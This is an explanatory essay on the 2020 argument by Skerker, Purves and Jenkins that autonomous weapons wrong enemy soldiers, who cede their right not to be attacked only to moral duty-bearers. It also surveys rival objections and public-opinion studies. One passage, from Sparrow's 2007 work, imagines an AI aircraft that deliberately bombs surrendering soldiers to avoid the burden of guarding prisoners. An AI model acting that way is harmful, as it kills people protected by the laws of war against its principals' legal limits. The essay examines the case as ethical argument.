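# Autonomous Weapons and the Moral Equality of Combatants: The Argument of Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020)

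## The question the paper asks and the earlier answers to it

An autonomous weapon system (AWS), once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Much of the debate about such weapons concerns civilians, and whether a machine could tell a gunman from a man carrying a metal tube. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins instead consider the killing of a soldier who is a legitimate target. If an enemy soldier may lawfully shoot him, why should it matter morally that a machine selected and killed him?

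Skerker, Purves and Jenkins answer that soldiers give up the right not to be attacked only to other agents who can bear moral duties, which a machine cannot do. An officer who sends a machine to choose and kill enemy soldiers therefore breaks the reciprocal arrangement that lets soldiers kill one another without wronging one another.

Skerker teaches military ethics at the US Naval Academy. Purves and Jenkins are philosophers who had already written together about AWS. Their paper appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* in February 2020 (volume 22, pages 197–209). The quotations here follow the penultimate draft, which is freely available. The three take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good AWS might do. They offer it as one principled objection, and as an explanation of why so many people find the idea of killing by robot "grotesque".

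Cruise missiles make the question hard. A missile officer on a submarine doesn't know whom he is about to kill and will never see them. Critics of AWS often complain of this kind of ignorance and distance, yet most people accept the cruise missile as an ordinary weapon of war. If an objection applies to both weapons, it isn't an objection to autonomy in particular. Skerker and his co-authors want an objection that applies to AWS but not to cruise missiles.

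### The terms, and a test for objections

The moral equality of combatants, named in the paper's title, is the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally permitted to fight and equally liable to attack, whichever side is just. Revisionists, led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, reject this doctrine and hold that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause do wrong by killing those who resist them.

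The doctrine can be stated precisely using two kinds of right. A claim-right places a duty on others, so if a person has a claim-right not to be attacked, others must not attack her. A liberty-right is a permission to do something without wronging anyone. A boxer in the ring has a liberty-right to hit his opponent, who has no claim-right against his punches but still has one against punches from the crowd. Under the moral equality of combatants, enemy soldiers are in roughly the same position as the boxers, and Skerker gives a contractual account of how they come to be in it.

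Skerker and colleagues look for a *deontological* objection to AWS, meaning one that would still count against AWS if using them gave the best results. By "best" they mean that the army achieves its just cause with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and its own troops. They admit that this definition of "deontological" is idiosyncratic, because many just war theorists treat the protection of civilians as a limit on what armies may do and not as a goal to maximise. The definition is still useful because it lets them grant every practical claim in favour of AWS and then check whether any objection remains.

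Several objections to autonomous weapons don't explain what would be wrong with a machine that worked perfectly. Errors of identification depend on the state of the technology, and better software or a narrower task might remove them. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, thinks machines might reliably pick out warships, tanks or aircraft within a set area long before they could tell insurgents from bystanders in a city. The objection about hacking wouldn't apply to a secure machine. The worry that governments will go to war more readily when they risk no troops of their own is also about results, and Sparrow points out that remotely piloted drones raise it just as much. These may well be the stronger reasons for caution about any weapon an army could field soon.

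Whether such weapons already exist depends on the definition. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition, quoted in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a supervisor can override it. The Phalanx gun, which American and British warships carry against incoming missiles, fits that definition when its crew leaves it to fire automatically. To exclude it, Sparrow adds the condition that the system must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. Governments have moved slowly on rules. In 2023 the parties to the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons asked an expert group to work out elements of a possible agreement in time for their 2026 review conference. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted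 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution calling for further consultations.

The philosophical argument concerns a machine far more capable than Phalanx, one that recognises combatants, detects when they surrender, and follows the laws of war at least as well as a human soldier does. Philosophers had offered three main reasons for objecting even to such a machine, and Skerker and colleagues think all three are inadequate.

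### Responsibility

The best-known earlier answer comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had accurate information about the situation and bombed the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

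Sparrow considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a system that learns from experience will make choices its designers didn't predict or control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The case for blaming the commanding officer is stronger, since an artillery commander answers for shells that land off target, but it treats the AWS as an inaccurate gun. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for decisions he didn't make.

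The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold an agent responsible only if we can make sense of punishing it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If one could, it would be a moral person, and its owners would have to mourn its destruction as they mourn a soldier's, which defeats the purpose of building it. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control what they do but understand too little to be responsible for it themselves.

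Skerker and colleagues set the argument out in steps:

1. An army may wage war only if we can justly hold someone morally responsible for the enemy soldiers it kills.
2. When an AWS does the killing, we cannot justly hold the programmer or the commanding officer responsible.
3. We cannot justly hold the AWS responsible either.
4. No other plausible candidate exists.
5. So, by 2, 3 and 4, no one is responsible for those deaths.
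6. So, by 1 and 5, waging war with AWS is impermissible.

The reply, which Purves and Jenkins had made in earlier work, is that the gap in blame matters only when there is something to blame someone for. If the machine never attacks a surrendering column or any other wrong target, they find it "mysterious" why we should be troubled that no one *would* have been accountable if it had.

This deals with the surrendering column, but it deals less well with step 1, which covers lawful killings as well as crimes. Sparrow's reason for that step was that an enemy's life is worth enough that someone should take responsibility for the decision to end it; otherwise, he wrote, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He also thought that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed a soldier and why, which they might want to know even if the death was lawful. So a flawless machine doesn't refute him,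 but he still has to explain why someone must be responsible for a killing in which nothing went wrong, and the 2007 paper gives little reason beyond the appeal to respect.

Other critics attack different steps. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that there is no gap, because our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by AWS. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. Their argument that these weapons are permissible does not rest simply on adding up lives saved and lost, so they accept the kind of moral framework Sparrow works in.

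### Respect

Sparrow returned to the idea of respect in 2016, drawing on "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel traced the rules of war to a requirement on how people treat each other even while fighting. Whatever one does to another person intentionally, Nagel wrote, "must be aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude to him and not merely to the situation. A soldier who shoots an enemy because that enemy is fighting him can meet this requirement, but a general who starves a city to weaken the army defending it does not, because he weakens the army by harming people who are not part of it.

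Sparrow takes this to require an "interpersonal" relationship between attacker and target. He argues that this relationship is missing when an AWS launches an attack, since in a sense no one decides whether the particular person targeted should live or die. He thinks it is profoundly disrespectful for a human death to have no human intention behind it.

He recognised that unless the machine is a moral agent, we can just as well describe it as a tool with which the officer kills, in which case the officer does have a relationship with the target. The officer may not know whom the machine will find, but the same is true of people who lay landmines or fire cruise missiles at coordinates. Skerker and colleagues add that if the machine were enough of a moral agent to come between officer and target, it could itself recognise the target as a combatant and a human being, and there would also be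 someone to hold responsible.

Jenkins and Purves had replied to Sparrow in *Robots and Respect* (2016), a short response that borrowed his title. They called the supposed difference between AWS and accepted weapons "illusory". They also argued that accuracy can be a form of respect. If an army may permissibly send soldiers on a mission, and sending machines instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending them is consistent with respect as most people understand it. The 2020 paper connects this to Nagel, arguing that an army that harms no civilians cannot be attacking its enemy through the lives of his countrymen.

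Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), turned to weapons that are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He held that counting the civilians a weapon spares does not settle how its user treats the people it is meant to kill. Skerker and colleagues find this unconvincing. The usual examples of evil means, such as starvation, poison gas and napalm, are cruel because they cause gratuitous suffering, but being shot by a robot need not hurt more than being shot by a person.

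It isn't clear that this refutes Sparrow. He begins his rejoinder by doubting that suffering can distinguish evil weapons from permitted ones, since the permitted ones cause so much of it. In his earlier article, he also gives the example of soldiers who mutilate the enemy's dead. They cause no suffering, but they commit a war crime because of the contempt they express.

The example raises a difficulty for Sparrow, because what counts as contempt for a corpse varies with custom, and he accepts that what counts as a contemptuous way of killing varies too. To show that killing by robot is contemptuous, he relies partly on a survey that found strong public hostility to it. Skerker and colleagues don't dismiss such data, but they want it examined critically before anyone treats it as decisive. They have good reason to, since the hostility is what they are trying to explain. An objection that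 rests on people's revulsion can't establish whether the revulsion is justified, and it would weaken if people got used to the machines.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins had already taken sides in this debate, criticising Sparrow's objection from respect and, before that, defending an objection of their own. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) gave two arguments against AWS. The first was that moral judgement does not reduce to rules that a programmer could write down, so machines will get some moral questions wrong. Only the second, which applies even if machines get every moral question right, passes the test for a deontological objection.

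Purves and his co-authors start from the familiar requirement of right intention in just war theory. A state must have a just cause for war and must fight for that cause, not use it as a pretext. They extend this requirement to the individual soldier who decides whether to kill, and they support the move with two cases. In the first, a man who hates a certain ethnic group joins a just war of defence because the invaders belong to it. He kills only enemy combatants, and only as the rules allow, but he does it out of racial hatred. In the second, a sociopath joins the same kind of war, perhaps because he enjoys following orders. He too keeps to the rules. He isn't a sadist, but the suffering he causes gives him no reason to hold back, and that makes him effective.

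Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who is uneasy about sending sociopaths to war should also be uneasy about autonomous weapon systems (AWS). On the most plausible accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require some kind of consciousness. A machine without beliefs and desires, like a sociopath, may kill correctly but not for a moral reason. To the objection that armies already contain some sociopaths, Purves and colleagues reply that failing to screen out a few is different from adopting a policy of deploying large numbers of them, and that an army that fields AWS has adopted such a policy. They accept that their concern could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

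Dombrovszki objects to extending the requirement of right intention to individual soldiers. Armies work by chain of command, and he thinks it may be enough that commanders give their orders with the right intention. He calls the machine's resemblance to a sociopath a feature and not a bug, because armies want a machine that follows directions precisely without moral feelings of its own. The first objection is the serious one, because the argument needs a requirement on the individual soldier as a premise. The best evidence for such a requirement is the racist soldier, since there seems to be something wrong with his killings even if his commanders had excellent intentions.

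Skerker, Purves and Jenkins raise a different difficulty for the objection, and two of them are in effect criticizing themselves. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so it will never kill out of hatred or revenge, as human soldiers sometimes do. If most soldiers acted from evil motives, a concern about motives would give us a reason to replace them with machines.

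Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, later developed this into a full reply. He compares the machine with regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, and concludes that the machine is morally preferable because it cannot act for the wrong ones. He holds that soldiers' reasons alone would justify preferring them to the machine only if the soldiers were ideal. He also considers whether a machine's behaviour might express the reasons of the commander who deployed it, and finds that this gives no reason to prefer human troops.

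How persuasive this is depends on which of the two cases one finds more troubling. The racist acts for a bad reason, so replacing him with a machine is an improvement. The sociopath merely lacks a good reason, as a machine does every time it kills. Young's conclusion therefore requires that occasional hateful killings be worse than a whole campaign of killings done for no moral reason, and people who find the sociopath just as disturbing as the racist may not accept that. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the 2015 argument, calling it unsound.

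Even a reader who accepts the requirement might wonder what it has to do with the dead soldier. The racist's motives are a fault in him, but any other soldier in his unit could have shot the same enemy combatant at the same moment without wronging him. It takes a further argument to show that the dead man himself has a complaint about the shooter's motives.

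## Why soldiers may kill one another: Skerker's contractual account

On Skerker's account, a soldier has no complaint when an enemy soldier kills him because soldiers have ceded their claim-right not to be attacked. This means they have given it up towards enemy soldiers but kept it against everyone else. Skerker and colleagues call this reciprocal arrangement the martial contract, though nobody signs it. It rests on a duty that Skerker thinks people have whether or not they ever join an army, so his explanation begins with police officers and taxes.

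### From police officers to soldiers

People can enjoy some rights, such as collective security, only as members of a group. Skerker and colleagues call these joint rights and hold that people are collectively responsible for securing them for one another. People meet much of that responsibility by setting up just institutions, such as governments and police forces. Most of it then passes to the institutions' staff, whose professional obligations become moral ones. A police officer, for example, has a moral duty to follow proper procedure.

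Everyone else keeps a duty to support these institutions by paying for them, obeying their rules and not subverting them. Less obviously, the duty also requires people to cede certain claim-rights to the institutions' staff. It requires this only when the staff are doing their jobs competently and insisting on the right would stop them from protecting the people they serve.

People ordinarily have a claim-right against being detained and questioned. But if everyone kept that right in full, the police could hardly investigate anything, and the rights of crime victims would go unprotected. Skerker therefore models the residents of a just state as ceding the right to police who respect due process. The police gain a liberty-right to detain someone on reasonable suspicion, and they do not wrong him by doing so, even if he turns out to be innocent. Brutal or corrupt officers do not gain this right.

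The duty to support just institutions derives from a more basic duty to protect the rights of other human beings, so it extends to just institutions in other countries. A tourist may never have paid tax in the country she is visiting, but she does wrong if she hinders its police in protecting the people who live there. She therefore cedes the same rights to the police, and they don't violate her rights when they make her obey a lawful command.

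Suppose A and B are soldiers whose states are at war. B's army exists to protect B's fellow citizens. A has a duty to support just foreign institutions, including B's army, and B cannot do his job if A keeps a full claim-right not to be attacked. So A cedes to B the right not to be targeted, and B gains a liberty-right to target him. B has the same duty towards A's state, so he cedes the same right and A gains the same permission. Each may then try to kill the other without wronging him, provided he follows military norms. Those norms benefit both men. For example, the principle of necessity lets A shoot the soldiers holding a hill that he has to take, and protects him from gratuitous violence when he holds the hill himself.

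### Why the consent is modelled, and why soldiers cede

Skerker and colleagues stress that a soldier's liability to attack doesn't depend on his express consent. By enlisting, a volunteer takes on a role in an adversarial system, and the philosopher then works out which norms people in that role would have reason to accept. In *The Moral Status of Combatants*, his book-length defence of the account, Skerker (2020) tests such norms by a "security standard". Seumas Miller (2021), in a review of the book, describes this standard as two rules. The first picks out the norms and tactics that win wars reliably, effectively, proportionately and efficiently, and the second selects the most rights-respecting of these. Skerker holds that everyone affected would consent to both rules.

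Because the consent is hypothetical, it can show that a rule is reasonable, but it doesn't bind anyone the way a signature does. The obligation to follow the rule has to come from the duty to support just institutions, and the contract describes what that duty requires.

Thomas Hurka argued in 2007 that volunteers on both sides give up their right not to be killed by entering military service. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers don't expressly waive anything, and that waiving the right to life would permit anyone to kill them. On their account, a soldier cedes the right only to enemy soldiers and keeps it against civilians and against irregular fighters who ignore the laws of war. Even an enemy soldier wrongs him by killing him wantonly or causing him unnecessary suffering. Hurka could answer that people can waive a right towards only some others, as boxers do, which would make the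 dispute largely about wording. The wording still matters for the argument about machines, because if soldiers give up the right to only one class of agents, we need to know who belongs to that class.

Skerker and colleagues give two reasons against a rule that permits only the just side to fight. First, considered before any particular war, soldiers on both sides have the same duty to protect their states, so there is no basis for giving only one side permission. Second, no international body with powers of enforcement can say definitively which side is just, so soldiers would have no authority to consult.

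This is a good argument for laws of war that treat both sides alike, but it may not settle the moral question. A court that cannot find out which of two brawlers started a fight may have to treat them the same, even though one of them did start it. Skerker needs the stronger claim that, without a judge, soldiers on the unjust side are morally permitted to kill, which revisionists deny.

### The case against equality, and Skerker's replies

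Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the standard modern statement of the doctrine, defended equality without a contract of Skerker's kind. As *Just War Theory & the Conduct of Asymmetric Warfare* summarises his view, soldiers fight largely out of loyalty and believe what their own side tells them about the cause, so they "face one another as moral equals". This reasoning applies to conscripts at least as well as to volunteers. Its weakness is that loyalty and false belief look more like excuses for killing than permission to kill. We may not blame a deceived soldier for joining an invasion, but the man he shoots still seems to have grounds for complaint.

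McMahan argues this point with the example of a bank robbery, which the political scientist Scott Sagan retells in an interview about his own research, Carnegie Council's *Just War, Unjust Soldiers, American Public Opinion* (2020). A police officer who draws a gun to stop a robber threatens the robber's life, but the robber gains no right to kill the officer. Gisbertz-Astolfi, in *Reduced Legal Equality of Combatants in War*, makes the same point with a German soldier who meets a Polish soldier during the invasion of Poland. If the German has a moral right to kill the Pole, then the Pole must have lost his right to life by defending his country, his family and himself, which is very hard to believe.

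Skerker first replies that the robbery is the wrong model. He thinks revisionists haven't justified their assumption that collective killing in war mirrors killing between individuals. He argues that a particular soldier's contribution can be justified even when the state's action is unjust. Miller, whose theory of institutions Skerker uses, is only partly persuaded. In his view, people who take part in good faith in a joint decision procedure normally commit themselves to its result, so they share responsibility for it, though the share may shrink to almost nothing in a very large organisation.

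Skerker's second reply is that soldiers have a duty to obey a lawful order to deploy, even in an unjust war, because no state could protect itself over time if its soldiers each decided which wars to fight. He compares the soldier to a judge who excludes inadmissible evidence and acquits a guilty defendant. The judge has done the right thing by the standards of the profession, and those standards outweigh the defendant's guilt.

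Miller grants that soldiers have a duty to deploy, but he asks why a war's manifest injustice doesn't override it. Soldiers have much less reason to trust a decision to go to war than a prison officer has to trust a verdict. Judges impartially apply fairly precise laws to established facts, whereas political leaders guess at what their enemies will do while pursuing their own national interest. Miller suggests that Skerker might require the leaders to be democratically elected. That would narrow the account, since the 2020 paper doesn't require a basically just state to be a democracy.

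In *War by Agreement* (2019), Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman treat the rules of war as a different contract, one between states. Letting soldiers fight without judging the cause benefits every decent state, because each needs an army that will defend it when ordered. The rule is also fair, because it gives all soldiers the same rights. Unlike Skerker's contract, this one has the advantage that states really have accepted such rules, in treaties and in practice. But Uwe Steinhoff and Arthur Ripstein doubt that any agreement could create permissions of this kind. It is harder to see how two governments could remove a man's complaint against the people invading his village by agreement than how they could agree on what their courts will punish.

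Skerker can answer that the soldier cedes his right because of a duty he already had, not because governments made a bargain. This answer depends on how far the duty extends. Skerker and colleagues say that one bad policy doesn't end the duty to support an institution, just as taxpayers shouldn't stop funding public schools because of a dubious curriculum one year. This looks like the weakest step in the account. The police example worked because officers could protect others only if people ceded their rights. An army that invades a neighbour for its oil isn't protecting anyone by doing so, and it seems a lot to ask the neighbour's soldiers to support that army with their lives.

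### Who falls outside the contract

Skerker and colleagues limit the account to volunteers who represent "basically just" states and follow military norms. A basically just state largely respects the basic rights of its inhabitants and enforces the law equitably. The account can also cover insurgents if they wear uniforms, carry their arms openly and obey the laws of war.

Skerker denies moral equality to soldiers who fight for a gravely unjust state, so he agrees with the revisionists about the Wehrmacht, and the German soldier in Poland is not a counterexample to his account. If interwar Poland counts as basically just, the account seems to permit only the Polish soldiers to kill, because the German has a duty to cede his right to them and they have no such duty towards the army of the Third Reich. A revisionist counterexample would have to involve a decent state that starts an unjust war.

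Conscripts are a bigger gap, since they fought most of the largest wars of the twentieth century. Skerker and colleagues say only that conscripts would need a more complex argument. That argument depends on why volunteers cede their rights. If the reason is the duty to support just institutions, conscripts have that duty too, and enlistment merely marks out who may be attacked. If the reason is the choice to enlist, conscripts have ceded nothing and every enemy who shoots at them wrongs them. The paper contains support for both readings. Skerker and colleagues ground the ceding of rights in the duty, but they also argue that a wounded volunteer cannot rationally resent the man who shot him because he freely entered the relationship.

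### Could a false doctrine still explain the aversion?

In the 2020 paper, Skerker and colleagues don't try to refute the revisionists, and they think they can explain the aversion to AWS without doing so. If the aversion comes from a belief in moral equality, people who hold that belief will feel the aversion even if the belief is false.

This fallback makes the claim psychological, so evidence can count against it. But if soldiers are wrong about equality, the explanation implies that their aversion rests on a mistake, and it gives nobody else a reason to share that aversion.

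The paper's only evidence that soldiers believe in equality is a footnote saying that one author has spent a career working with the US military and that, in his experience, its personnel "overwhelmingly accept" the doctrine for conventional adversaries. Sagan has a similar impression. He told Carnegie Council that senior American officers have all trained partly on *Just and Unjust Wars*, and described a two-star general who brought his dog-eared copy from West Point for Walzer to sign. Both accounts are informed impressions of one country's armed forces rather than measurements.

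A survey on AWS fits the hypothesis that the aversion to these weapons comes from how soldiers understand their profession. The political scientist Charli Carpenter polled Americans in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed the weapons. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and their families, and strongest among troops on active duty (Carpenter 2013, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Soldiers may have other reasons for their opposition, such as knowing from experience how often military equipment fails.

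Skerker and colleagues add that "perhaps the general public" understands soldiering in the same way, but the evidence is against them. Nine studies in Watkins and Goodwin's *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war* (2019) consistently found that people judge a soldier's actions partly by the justice of his cause. In *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality*, a summary for the legal website Just Security, Watkins and Goodwin report that more than half of their American participants endorsed equality when it was explained to them. Yet when a soldier shot a fleeing enemy, participants found the act much more defensible if he was on the just side. Telling them that the soldier was obeying an order made no difference, which is awkward for any defence of equality that relies on obedience.

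Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found the same pattern in a sample of 750 American adults, as Stanford News reported in *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes* (2019). Participants read one of five news stories in which soldiers from an invented country, Eastland, attacked a base in another, Westria, and killed 500 troops. The soldiers had acted ethically according to 62.8% of participants when the attack was part of a war of self-defence, and 22% when it was part of a war of aggression. Many wanted the soldiers punished just for fighting in the war of aggression, without any war crime, with 56.9% supporting imprisonment and 40.6% supporting execution. Support for execution was 21.8% among participants who read that the aggressor's soldiers were reluctant conscripts.

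Watkins and Goodwin also found that people judged the two sides' soldiers more equally when both sides were conscripts who had protested against the war. Skerker's account leaves out unwilling conscripts, the case in which public judgment comes nearest to equality.

A weaker version of the explanation might still be right. Perhaps it requires only that people think soldiers may kill soldiers in war, even if they don't think both sides are equal. *The principle of discrimination* provides some support for this in two studies of 300 and 229 American online workers. Participants judged killing by soldiers, and killing of soldiers, more permissible than killing by or of civilians, though neither study covered machines.

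### What people object to in autonomous weapons

Direct surveys show widespread opposition to AWS, but less agreement on the reason. In cross-national polls by Ipsos for Human Rights Watch, about 61% of respondents opposed AWS. In the 2020 poll, 66% of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line, and 53% said they would be unaccountable.

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how firm such opposition is. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question, and opposition fell when he told some respondents that AWS would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Carpenter objected to these conditions in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Horowitz conceded on the same blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that he had included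 no condition in which AWS were worse than other weapons. He suspected that such a condition would have raised opposition, but he had wanted to test whether the opposition Carpenter found would persist when people heard about the weapons' advantages. The drop in opposition suggests that many of those respondents were not expressing a deontological objection.

The most detailed experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a strike on a suspected Boko Haram training camp in Nigeria. When participants had no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. When they learned that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly more error-prone, the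 odds rose about another tenfold. A larger gap in accuracy produced no further significant rise, so some people still objected to the autonomous drone however much more accurate it was.

Part of the initial aversion came from pessimism about the machine's accuracy. In a separate sample of 300, participants put the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. But those who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the human pilot. In a third sample, of 1,037 people, 41% called killing by the computer program less ethical than killing by the pilot, though 71% saw no difference in human dignity. Some people do seem to have a principled aversion for Skerker and colleagues to explain, but they are far fewer than the 93% who first rejected the autonomous drone.

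It is also doubtful that the martial contract explains the remaining opposition to AWS. Boko Haram's fighters are hardly partners in a reciprocal arrangement with the UN force in the story, yet participants still disliked sending a machine to kill them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later worked with Anja Dahlmann on an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the enemy. PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about the risk of error moved opinion similarly in all four countries, but that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. If people objected to AWS because the weapons violate a contract between soldiers, they should object more when the targets are a state's soldiers. A null result in one experiment isn't conclusive, but this is the nearest thing to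 a direct test of the contractual explanation, and the result counts against it.

The newest large survey is more compatible with a principled objection. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People who rejected machine killing on principle gave it lower ratings, but a person's view of AI's general benefits predicted the rating about four times as strongly as that objection did. The survey described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have drawn more principled opposition.

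Skerker and his colleagues don't all share the aversion they are trying to explain. They observe that being killed by a terrorist, even one disguised as a civilian, seems to provoke a very different emotion from being killed by a robot, but they add in a footnote that one of the three doesn't feel this difference. Even for those who do feel it, the comparison is a problem for the contractual explanation. Soldiers haven't ceded their rights to terrorists either, so if the horror came only from the killer's lack of permission, the two deaths should seem equally horrible.

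## Why the permission does not pass to a machine

Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine cannot receive the permission to kill that soldiers give their enemies, and that an officer cannot pass his own on to it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Soldiers cede the right not to be attacked only to agents who can hold the permission this creates.
2. Only duty-bearers, meaning agents able to understand, weigh and act on moral duties, can hold a permission.
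3. An AWS is not a duty-bearer.
4. So, by 1, 2 and 3, soldiers do not cede the right to an AWS.
5. An officer's permission to attack enemy soldiers does not allow him to hand the task to something to which they cannot cede the right.
6. So, by 4 and 5, an officer who deploys an AWS against enemy soldiers wrongs them. He also disrespects them, because he does not treat them as moral equals worthy of a reciprocal relationship.

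The reason for step 2 is that a permission lets its holder choose to do something that would otherwise be wrong. A power lathe has no duties, so a permission has nothing to release it from. But if an AWS has no duties, it cannot breach one, so when it kills a soldier, the officer wrongs him and the machine does not. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5, which applies only if the officer really hands over the targeting rather than doing it himself with a complicated tool.

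Soldiers cede the right to agents who can reason about moral considerations, whether or not those agents are human. A machine that could do so in the full sense would qualify, but according to step 3 of the argument, machines can't.

### What a duty-bearer needs

Step 3 is easy to accept for ordinary machines, since nobody cedes rights to them. But Skerker and colleagues admit that relying on this alone would beg the question against people who expect future weapons to be much more like humans, so they set out ten conditions for being a duty-bearer.

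The capacity for moral responsibility has five parts. An agent with this capacity can act voluntarily and intentionally, is physically free to act or refrain, and has a basic understanding of how her actions affect people and things. She can also form a particular intention and carry it out, and form intentions in response to moral or non-moral reasons.

The other five make up moral maturity. A mature agent largely controls her impulses, has morally significant interests of her own, and appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her interests and other people's. She can judge when duty requires her not to pursue her interests, and whether to use her rights when doing so would affect someone else. A landlord exercises this last ability when she puts off evicting a tenant whose serious illness has made him late with the rent, though she has the right to evict him.

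Skerker and colleagues do not apply two of the ten conditions to machines. One involves controlling impulses, and robots have no impulses of the relevant sort. The other is whether an AWS would refrain from using its rights, which assumes that it has some, and that is the question at issue. This second condition does reappear later in the paper, in a list of what an AWS lacks.

A duty-bearer must be mature, which requires following the rules for moral reasons that she has made her own. A boy who refrains from hitting his brother because he fears punishment is obedient, and a person in a coma violates nobody's rights, but neither is a duty-bearer.

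### Why good behaviour is not enough

Skerker and colleagues grant that a future AWS might, besides obeying the laws of war, have functional equivalents of everything in the first group of conditions, so that it acts just as a morally responsible agent would. They still deny that it would be morally mature. Its programmers could give it moral rules, but it would not understand them *as* moral rules, different in kind from the rules of a game or the rules for matching shirts and ties.

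They trace this to the value of life. In their view, understanding what it means to kill a man requires appreciating how much his life matters to him, which is possible only for someone who has felt that their own life matters. People come to feel this partly through a sense of their own mortality, which teenagers often lack and which deepens with age, and partly through choosing some projects over others, working at them, and being hurt when they fail. They can then easily see that other people's lives are just as complex and valuable. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins think a machine probably feels nothing at all. It could log everything it had ever done and have no sense of its own history, and it has no experience of valuing its own life to project onto its target.

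One objection is that a machine probably couldn't weigh civilian deaths against military gains without understanding the value of lives. Skerker and colleagues answer by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier may take a camera for a gun (an empirical mistake), weigh the considerations wrongly when he knows all the facts (a moral mistake), or judge correctly and then miss because he is tired (a practical mistake). A machine might make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it would follow the rules as well as soldiers do, even without the capacities for moral agency.

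That is a fair account of how a machine could match a soldier's overall record while being worse at moral judgment. But it doesn't apply to the more capable machine they have already granted, which acts exactly as a responsible agent would and so presumably gets the moral questions right too. Their only argument for denying that this machine bears duties is the one about valuing one's own life.

### Dogs, children and sociopaths

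To support step 3, Skerker and colleagues argue that an enemy would also wrong soldiers by attacking them with an army of trained dogs, children, mental patients with violent hallucinations, or sociopaths who enjoy killing. None of these are duty-bearers, because they can't see their enemy as morally valuable, don't deliberate about moral reasons, or feel no moral tension about what they do. An AWS is even less able to be a duty-bearer than the sociopath, who at least values his own life.

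Each of these cases involves a wrong that the AWS in the argument does not commit. The most obvious wrong in using an army of children is the harm to the children. Hallucinating patients would attack the wrong people, and sadists would cause needless suffering. The rule-abiding sociopath imagined by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is a closer parallel. It is much less obvious that the enemy soldiers he shoots have a complaint that his comrades' victims lack.

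A duty-bearer, by contrast, can suffer over a decision to kill. She may need a quiet moment afterwards, or feel what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the emotion that follows causing harm without being at fault. Skerker and colleagues don't require her to feel it. She needs only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not she exercises it. An experienced soldier may kill without much emotion, and a submarine's missile officer never sees the people he kills, but both are able to grapple with the seriousness of what they are doing.

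On this view, a soldier has no complaint about his killer's motives. Even a soldier who kills out of racial hatred has the capacity for moral reasons, so his victim had ceded the right to him, whatever else is wrong with the killing. But it is odd that an unused capacity should matter so much to the person who dies. The best defence is probably that the capacity determines who can be party to the arrangement at all. Similarly, adults may vote because they are able to think about politics, and their votes count even when they haven't done so.

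### Handing over a task

Step 5 rests on two civilian analogies. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but this doesn't permit him to send them to another firm. An executive negotiating a deal can't transfer her authority to her seven-year-old daughter.

The accountant does wrong by sending the files only because the client hasn't agreed to it. If the same were true of AWS, two states could agree that their soldiers accept attack by machine, and the objection would no longer apply. Skerker and colleagues need the stronger claim that soldiers *cannot* cede the right to a machine. Only the case of the daughter supports that claim, because she is unable to exercise the authority and nobody's consent would change that.

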